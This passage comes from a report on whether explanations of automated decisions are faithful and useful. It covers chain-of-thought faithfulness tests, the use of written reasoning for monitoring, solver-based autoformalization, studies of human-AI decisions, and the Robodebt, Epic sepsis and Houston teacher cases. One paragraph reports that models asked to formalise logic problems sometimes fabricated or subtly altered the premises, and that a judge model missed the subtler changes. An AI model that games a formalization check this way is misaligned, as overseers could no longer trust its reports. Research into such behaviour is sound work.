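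The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One question concerns a population in which 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued to 6%, then chose 4.67% from the list of options, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The answer clearly depended on the reasoning but did not follow from it. Tests of this kind can show that the model used its reasoning, but that does not establish that the reasoning justifies the answer.

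Two further tests checked for hidden computation. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from extra time alone. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry hidden information. Both results are reassuring, but they come from a single model that is now several years old. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning for most tasks, probably because they could do more of the tasks without it.

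Deleting a model's written reasoning and altering it can give opposite impressions of how much the answer depends on it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, where the models hardly needed their own reasoning, replacing it with incorrect reasoning changed more than half the answers for every model.

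*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests this is partly because a model reading a finished chain of thought may mostly copy the answer stated in it, regardless of the steps before it. If so, altering a sentence like "so the answer is C" will have a large effect on the model's output, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the model follows the argument.

### Are the rejected alternatives real?

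A doctor who reads Construe's tree can assume that the program developed the hypotheses it abandoned. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested whether the same is true of a chain of thought. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and measured its confidence in that answer. They used three models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only those where the reasoning had made a large difference.

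A model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence in its reasoning, called the commitment boundary. Before that sentence, models often held one or more other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. These look like genuine rejected hypotheses, because a model that attempted the same problem several times tended to go through the same wrong guesses at similar points.

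The models kept writing after the boundary, adding hedges, challenges to their own answers and promises to check again, but removing all of this text did not change the answer. One model, Gemma 4, often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its text. A reader who sees "wait, let me consider the other option" near the end may think that the model seriously considered the alternative, when its answer was already fixed.

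Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in the reasoning of another model, gpt-oss-20b:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text clearly matters less, though altering half its numbers still changed 28% of the answers. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the researchers deleted the later text when they altered the earlier part, which left the model no chance to recover from an error.

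A chain of thought can contain a real search path, but nothing in the text marks where the search ended. Finding that point takes many extra runs of the model or a probe (a small classifier) trained on its internal activity, and a customer who has only the text can do neither. Even when the model did try and reject a guess, the reason it wrote down may not be why it rejected it.

### When the model needs the text

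Written reasoning seems more informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a clue was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) concludes that written reasoning may be good enough for monitoring even if it is not a complete account.

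There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to store intermediate results in the text it writes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a version of this for what it calls maximally serial tasks. For these tasks, replacing the chain of thought with text that does not depend on it reduces accuracy to what the model could have managed without reasoning, however its developers trained it.

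The theorem shows that the content of the text is necessary, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle store its intermediate results in a private code. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view that the chain of thought is a written part of the computation rather than a message to a reader. The text can still be informative, just as an engineer's rough calculations are informative even if she didn't write them to explain her work.

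Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce hidden influence. When Gema and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS models reason at greater length, hidden influence fell in every condition, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

Most decisions about people do not require a long series of dependent steps. The two loan rules need three checks, which a modern model can probably apply without writing anything down. The tests suggest that written reasoning is least reliable when the model does not need it to reach an answer. A lender could therefore get an unfaithful account of an ordinary refusal, even from a model that accounts faithfully for a difficult calculation.

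### Passing the problem to a solver

An engineer can avoid the problem by not letting the language model draw the conclusion. The model translates the question into logic, and a solver does the reasoning:

1. **Translate.** The model turns the rules, the facts and the question into formulas.
2. **Solve.** A solver determines whether the conclusion follows.
3. **Check.** If the solver writes a proof log, a checker verifies it.
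4. **Report.** The model, or a template, puts the result into ordinary language.

The answer now has to follow from the formulas, and the solver's record shows how. The first step, translating the problem from words into formulas, is called autoformalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, explains that this step is necessary because solvers are reliable but accept only precise logical input, while people state their problems in words.

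Suppose the lender's handbook reads: "Approve applicants with high income and low debt or a guarantor." In the report's earlier notation, this could mean (I and L) or G, which is the lender's actual policy. It could also mean I and (L or G). For an applicant with low income and a guarantor, the first formula leads to approval and the second doesn't. A solver will reason correctly from either formula and a checker will accept both proofs, so nothing after step 1 can reveal that the model chose the wrong reading.

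Ambiguity is only one source of error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) mentions models that misuse the formal language, cover only the common cases, or omit part of a sentence. Translating an argument one step at a time makes each translation easier, but *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that the translator occasionally leaves out a condition from an earlier step. The solver may then report a mistake in a correct argument.

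A translator can also add assumptions that are not in the text. The handbook, like the original loan rules, omits the premise that the lender approves loans only in the cases listed. A solver given only the handbook would therefore not confirm a refusal, which exposes the gap. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, also found that language models often accepted a conclusion that the solver left open, because the models relied on assumptions that were not in the text. If the translator writes such an assumption into the formulas without flagging it, the solver will accept the conclusion too. *Know Your Limits* identifies translation as the main bottleneck, and the hard part is often deciding which unstated assumptions belong in the formulas.

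A second language model is not a dependable check on whether written reasoning justifies an answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on formalising 303 logic problems for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A language model acting as judge caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes to the premises.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) propose a better method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on rules from Texas's transportation code and its parks and wildlife code. Even after attempts at repair, the rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The test therefore picks out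 riskier translations without a correct answer to compare them with.

Comparing the two formulas can still miss a consistent misreading. If the model first reads the handbook as I and (L or G), the English version might be "Approve applicants who have a high income and also have either low debt or a guarantor." That sentence is unambiguous, so the second formula will match the first and the wrong rule will pass. The English version is still worth keeping because the lender can read it and object.

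Amazon sells a commercial version called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a company's policy document into logical rules and tests a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is its own figure for the best case. Customers would need to know how often the system correctly translates their own policies and their users' questions into logic.

### Mathematics with and without Lean

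Mathematics suits this approach best because its statements are already fairly precise. In February 2026 OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions*, which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI acknowledged that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review. A persuasive paragraph can contain a gap that may take a specialist days to find.

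OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, came with Lean proofs for all ten results. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contained no such placeholders.

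OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each result. The narration may help a mathematician see where an idea came from, but Lean would accept the same proof even if the narration were made up. She still has to read the formal statement of each theorem, the definitions and any extra axioms to make sure that Lean has verified the claim in the manuscript and not an easier one with a similar name. This is usually far less work than checking the proof.

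An argument from February may look as convincing as one from August, but a reader has to check every step of it or trust the model. With the August argument, she can concentrate on the statement.

### Real quotations, doubtful ratings

Most judgements about people can't be formalised in Lean, because nobody can write down axioms for, for example, whether an interview answer shows good judgement. A more modest safeguard is to make the model quote its evidence and to check the quotation. Alsayed (2026) tested this in *When AI Should Not Decide*, using automated job interviews for software, customer support and operations roles.

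A language model assessed each answer on three criteria. For each criterion, it reported positive evidence, negative evidence or too little evidence, with a supporting quotation where needed. An ordinary program then searched for the quotation in the candidate's answer. The scheme recommended advancing the candidate if there was verified positive evidence on all three criteria, recommended against if there was verified negative evidence on any of them, and otherwise made no recommendation. It thus distinguishes "she did not show this skill" from "she lacks this skill", much as Doyle's system distinguishes "out" from "false".

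In the final test, 608 of 648 assessments had a verified quotation, 34 did not require one, and six failed. Inventing quotations was therefore not the model's main problem, but a real quotation can still fail to support the rating. For example, a candidate might say "I always ask a colleague to look at my changes", and the model could cite this as evidence that she writes good tests.

Alsayed compared the resulting recommendations with reference judgements on 216 answers:

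| Method | Recommendations made | Disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 154 | 3 |
| Evidence categories | 200 | 9 |
| Evidence categories, quotations checked | 195 | 8 |
| The same, plus a consistency check on rewordings | 184 | 7 |

Checking quotations removed one disagreement. In an earlier round it removed none, and the system made six fewer recommendations. The consistency check withheld recommendations when equivalent wordings of an answer got different results. It withheld 11 more in the final test, and ten of those had agreed with the reference.

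These figures can't show which method is most accurate, because the answers were synthetic, the reference judgements came mostly from the same family of models that had written the answers, and no occupational experts reviewed them. Whatever the figures, matching text can establish only that the candidate used certain words, and somebody still has to judge what those words show. A candidate who sees the quotation beside her rating can at least argue that the model misread her, which she couldn't do from a score of 2 out of 4 alone.

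## Experiments and surveys: do explanations help the people who decide?

A doctor may want a program to explain its advice, and find the advice more convincing when it does, but still make no better diagnoses than before. Researchers have measured each of these outcomes, mostly in separate studies, and a good result on one does not reliably predict a good result on the others.

### What doctors ask for

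In 1980, Stanford University offered doctors a course on medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, sent a questionnaire to the people who had registered and to 149 other doctors with ties to Stanford's medical school. They received replies from 146 physicians, 85 from the course and 61 from the second group. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a program that gives medical advice, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are the top three and the bottom three:

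| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

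The physicians rated explanation highest, far above freedom from error. These ratings are consistent, since a doctor who expects some mistakes needs a way to catch them. But most of the physicians could only imagine the product they were describing, and 46% had no experience with computers. Teach and Shortliffe also say they cannot be certain that the results apply to the whole country, because nearly everyone in the sample had some connection to academic medicine.

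A more recent survey asked 97 clinicians from several specialties about Grad-CAM, a method that produces heat maps to explain how a network classified an image. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, the clinicians rated the maps highly for understandability and trust. They were judging a particular kind of explanation, whereas the Stanford physicians had said what they would want. Neither survey tested whether an explanation would help a doctor notice a wrong answer.

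### What makes advice persuasive

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, directly compared three kinds of account that rule systems can give. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system with the help of:

- **a trace**, which lists the steps the program took, as MYCIN's HOW command did;
- **a justification**, which gives the reasons behind a step, like the reason for the tetracycline rule that MYCIN lacked;
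- **a statement of strategy**, which describes the program's overall plan, as Clancey tried to do in NEOMYCIN.

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the program's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's emphasis on the reasons behind the rules. But the study was small and measured persuasion, which improves decisions only when the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields are also least able to tell when a persuasive justification supports bad advice.

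Users may not look at an explanation even when they would value it. A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found that justifications improved people's opinion of a system on nearly every measure, including ease of use. It also found that having to press even a single key may put people off viewing an explanation. Doctors using MYCIN had to do more than that, typing WHY to ask for one.

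### A readable model and an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some also saw the calculation, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

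In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box (p = 0.5). Following the model would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then showed all participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it counted the bathrooms without adjusting for the number of bedrooms. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, and of about 0.34 in a second experiment with lower prices. These effects are fairly small, but advocates of readable models would expect the opposite.

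Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the strange apartment. When participants in the third experiment made their own estimates before seeing the model, the gap disappeared. In the fourth, the gap returned among people who got no warning, but it was not significant among those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. A reader could have used the $350,000 figure to see exactly what was wrong with the prediction, but only after noticing the extra bathrooms.

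### People and a program of equal skill

If a program is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their scores. An explanation can then seem helpful even if it only encourages blind trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the program and unassisted people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task.

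On the beer reviews, the program was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the program's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights explaining the answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, an effect researchers call over-reliance. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the program's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to be sceptical.

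On the beer reviews, 70% of users who saw the best explanations, highlights chosen by a person, found the program's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The users who saw these highlights were not significantly more accurate.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors know much more about diagnosis than people recruited online know about apartment prices, so they might be better at spotting a bad explanation. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested this in a trial published in December 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see a program's predictions with explanations and 231 to see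 the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations showed this bias openly by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from a normal model, with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. Biased predictions lowered accuracy to 11.3 points below that baseline, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

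Later research has not produced a clear answer, partly because, as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out, studies often use automated measures instead of testing explanations on users. The systematic review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a program's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well:

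| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scan | 82.5% |
| The scan and a prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, a prediction and a heat map | 88.5% |

The prediction helped significantly, but the heat map added only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, the review also lists this study among three, out of 11, that showed signs of over-reliance or similar biases. Evidence on trust is also mixed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust when they are clear and relevant, but can have no effect or even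 lower it when they are confusing.

### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

Their main example is a maze. A program reports that the maze can be solved and highlights a path. A person can trace the path with her finger in a few seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, she solves the maze herself. If solving takes s seconds, checking takes c seconds and the path is valid with probability a, her average time is c + (1 − a)·s, so checking first saves time whenever c < a·s. For example, if solving takes 60 seconds, checking takes 10 and the path is valid 70% of the time, she needs 28 seconds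 on average.

Checking can improve accuracy too. If she can always tell whether the program is right, and solves a share h of the remaining problems correctly, the two together get

a + (1 − a)h

of the answers right. Fok and Weld calculate that a person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with a program that is right only 10% of the time. For the beer reviews, the same formula gives 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82, or about 97%, if people do as well on the program's mistakes as on other reviews. With explanations, they reached 88%. The highlighted words evidently did not let them verify the answers, because a review can contain several enthusiastic phrases and still end in disappointment.

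Fok and Weld compare their account with 29 results from earlier studies, counting a success when people and program together beat either one alone:

| Could users verify the answer from the explanation? | Success | Success, but also without explanations | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The fit is perfect, but this is less impressive because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They count a written rationale as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law-school questions. They have good reasons, since a quotation from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born, while a wrong answer to a logic question can be given a plausible argument. Still, a fairer test would have independent judges classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiment. In two of the five successes the explanation was also interactive,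 which may have helped.

The account explains the apartment results fairly well, because the price of a bathroom in the model does not tell anyone what the apartment is worth. The distraction theory better explains why seeing the calculation made people worse at correcting a mistake. Jabbour's trial is harder to explain. A highlight on the bones does not show what is wrong with the patient's lungs, so it makes sense that clinicians could not use it to find the right diagnosis. But they could have ignored the prediction and done as well as they did alone. Fok and Weld note that a program can be right for the wrong reason, which may make a strange explanation seem like weak grounds for rejecting its answer.

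On this account, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The person checking the maze doesn't need to know whether the program found the highlighted path by searching or invented it afterwards. But some answers have no convenient check even if the explanation is faithful. For instance, an invalid path doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

A loan officer can quickly check the refused applicant's debt and missing guarantor, but nobody can verify whether she would repay. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications, one who defaults and one who repays. No explanation based on the applications could have distinguished them.

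### Showing the alternatives

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the program's second choice. People judging a review saw the most positive and the most negative words in different colours, and people answering a logic question saw a short argument for each of the two leading options. This did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks, compared with explaining only the first choice. An adaptive version, which explained the second choice only when the program was unsure, made people less likely to follow the program in those cases. It did not improve their accuracy, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find a better one.

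These explanations gave the case for the runner-up but not the reasons the program had ranked it lower. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in Japan that gave 11 of 22 physicians a list of ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 written cases. Half of the lists lacked the correct diagnosis. This design can test whether a list broadens or narrows doctors' thinking, but not whether they benefit from learning why a program rejected a diagnosis, which Construe's tree would show them.

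Fok and Weld predict that alternatives will help when they make an answer easier to verify. If a maze has three exits and a program picks the second as the closest, people can't check that answer from the path to the second exit alone. Fok and Weld expect people to do better when shown the shortest path to each exit, because they can compare the lengths. This is reasonable, but people still can't be sure from the three paths that the program found the shortest ones to the exits it rejected. Construe's users have the same problem with rhythms that it rejected for low coverage.

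A program could also make no recommendation and present evidence for and against each hypothesis. Fok and Weld think this could keep people from settling on the program's first answer, but would take more time and effort.

### What short experiments miss

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid their participants a flat fee, so careful estimates earned nothing extra. Bansal and colleagues paid for each correct answer and added a bonus for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, which participants could not reach by copying the program. Explanations did not improve accuracy in either study, so poor incentives are unlikely to be the whole reason. But Bansal's participants spent only about 17 seconds on each review and learned immediately whether they were right. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

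Experiments with clinicians can also differ from clinical work in ways that affect the results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students looked at X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and their accuracy was lower than in other recent research. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that merely persuades people to follow the advice will appear to improve their decisions.

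A 15-minute session also can't show whether people gradually learn when to distrust a system. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with this, and they limit their argument to people deciding individual cases. Engineers and auditors have more time and a different task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found where their own model was likely to make a mistake by reading the same coefficients that distracted their participants. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much another bathroom raised the predicted price. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

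## Deployed decisions: what records and reasons did for those affected

Participants in experiments mostly judge cases that concern somebody else. A person affected by a real decision has more at stake and may know facts that the program lacks, such as which weeks of the year she worked. Whether that knowledge helps her depends on what the organisation recorded, who can see the record, and whether anyone who can change the decision listens to her.

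### Robodebt: correct arithmetic, false premise

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, commonly called Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of social security. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how it worked. By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their income fortnightly. Robodebt took a person's income from tax records, which covered a longer period, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared these averages with the income the person had reported.

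Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (These are invented amounts.) For each fortnight on benefits, the two methods give:

| | Her actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 |
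| Reduction in benefit | 0 | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 150 |
| Benefit paid | 600 | 600 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 450 |

Averaging gives her a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The mistake is the premise that she earned her income evenly over the year; the arithmetic in the right-hand column and the tax office's annual total are both correct. That premise holds for people with a steady wage, but many recipients had casual or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later royal commission, adds in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

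The system gave people a chance to object by sending them a letter about the discrepancy, with a deadline for confirming or updating their income. If they didn't send enough payslips or bank statements to explain the difference, it used the averaged figures. Many people had trouble finding payslips from several years earlier, so missing documents counted against them, much as a lender's program might treat an empty guarantor field as proof that the applicant has no guarantor.

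The method was unlawful because the benefit depended on actual fortnightly income, which an average does not establish. The court's declaration covers debts for which the government had only the tax data and no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. Such a debt was invalid even if the person had been overpaid, because the government had no adequate grounds for claiming it.

The calculation was simple enough for members of Australia's administrative tribunal to see what was wrong with it, and by the end of May 2017 they had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government kept using the method and did not appeal, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and no court settled the question for everyone. In November 2019, in a test case, the government agreed to a declaration that one such debt was invalid. By then it had unlawfully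 claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

The record of a calculation also couldn't show why officials had chosen the method, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline didn't contain the reason for it. That information was in the government's internal files, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the royal commission's account of those files. In late 2014, the social services department's lawyers had expressed concern that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that later went to the cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

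These files made a large difference to the people affected. When the court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the system was unlawful. The commission then made thousands of documents public. In June 2026 the court replaced the settlement with one under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. The new settlement also resolves, without a trial, a claim that officials knew the system was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to the possibility.

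### An audit without access to the model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, calculates a score meant to help staff identify patients with sepsis early. Epic Systems sells the model, which is proprietary. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company developed and validated it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

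*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

The researchers could find the problem from the model's scores and the patients' records, both of which a hospital has, without needing to know how the model calculated the scores. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have discovered it, because even a good model is sometimes wrong. She also can't use the audit to tell which of today's scores to distrust.

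The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as a correct answer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Explaining how the model reached a particular score would not have settled this dispute over the definition.

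### Teachers who could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2016, Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributed to her pupils' progress in tests. Education Week (2017) reports that the scores made up a significant part of a teacher's evaluation and that the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. Courthouse News reports that the district had announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also reports that the SAS Institute, the private company that calculated the scores, treated its algorithms as trade secrets and shared them with neither the teachers nor the district.

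A teacher with a low score was in much the same position as the loan applicant with her 0.83. If the program had counted another teacher's pupils as hers, she could not have told from the score, and the district could not have checked it for her.

The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, arguing that teachers facing dismissal had a right to know the evidence against them in enough detail to show any mistake in the decision. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas described a tension between a company's understandable secrecy and the constitutional right to due process. He refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that they had been denied a fair procedure, and the two sides settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national organisation, said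 the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The case didn't establish how many scores were wrong. The district had rated one plaintiff, the award-winning teacher Daniel Santos, as ineffective. His awards are a reason to check his score, but awards and test results may measure different things.

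An audit like the one in Michigan would also have been harder in Houston, because a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but no later record shows how good a teacher was. Without an outcome to compare a score with, people have to check the calculation and its input data, and in Houston they could check neither.

### How much such cases can prove

Court cases and news reports show that a certain kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is, because they overrepresent failures. A benefits program that calculates everyone's payments correctly doesn't lead to a class action, and a satisfied hospital is less newsworthy than a popular product that performs badly. Fierce Healthcare did note that some healthcare providers had reported success with Epic's sepsis model.

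The bias may also differ between the two kinds of system. A person who can follow a calculation can object to a specific step, so the failures of rule systems may come to light more often. A faulty secret score could go unnoticed for years. If so, a count of published failures would make rule systems look worse than they are.

The cases also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a readable record. Under Robodebt, the state used its power to demand money from people who had little, while the sepsis score was only advice to hospital staff. Robodebt does show that a method simple enough to check by hand can still harm hundreds of thousands of people.

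### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they are based solely on automated processing. Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

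A lender might try to avoid these rules by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

In February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on how much a person affected by an automated decision could find out about it. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment,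 as datenschutz notizen quotes it, requires a concise and intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

This is why handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A list of every weight in a neural network is complete and accurate but useless to a phone customer. She needs to know which facts about her the company used and how they affected the result. But the words "actually applied" rule out a clear but false explanation, such as one that cites debt when the postcode decided the case. The court requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible, two aims that Phillips and colleagues warned can conflict.

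Companies often object that such an explanation would reveal trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must then inform an authority or court, which weighs the rights and interests on both sides. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that the proceedings can take place in private. This is an improvement on what the Houston teachers faced, but a judge who examines the material in private can check the formula and still probably won't notice that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The customer would notice at once, so she should at least see the facts that the company used about her.

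### An event log is not a justification

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For the refused loan applicant, such a log might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Application 512 received |
| 09:14:03 | Classifier, version 3.2, returns "refuse, 0.83" |
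| 09:14:09 | Loan officer confirms |
| 09:15:00 | Letter sent |

An event log records what happened and when, while a justification gives the premises and steps that support the conclusion. The log of a loan refusal can be accurate and complete without containing a reason for the refusal. "The applicant has high debt and no guarantor, and we approve applicants with high debt only if they have a guarantor" justifies the refusal under the lender's rules, but it doesn't show which version of the program ran or whether a person reviewed the result.

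Some records serve as both an audit trail and a justification. MYCIN's history tree shows what the program did and contains the rules and answers that support its conclusion. A solver's proof log, though called a log, is also a justification because its entries are inference steps.

The event log is still useful to an auditor. It records that the officer took six seconds to confirm the refusal, which suggests that the program effectively made the decision. An engineer can rerun the case and work out a sufficient reason months later, but only if the lender kept the applicant's data and version 3.2 of the classifier. Stored scores from thousands of applications would also allow an audit like the one in Michigan, at least for the loans that the lender approved.

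In Robodebt, a perfect event log would have shown that the system sent each letter on time and calculated each average as intended. An auditor could not have told from the log that the method was unlawful.

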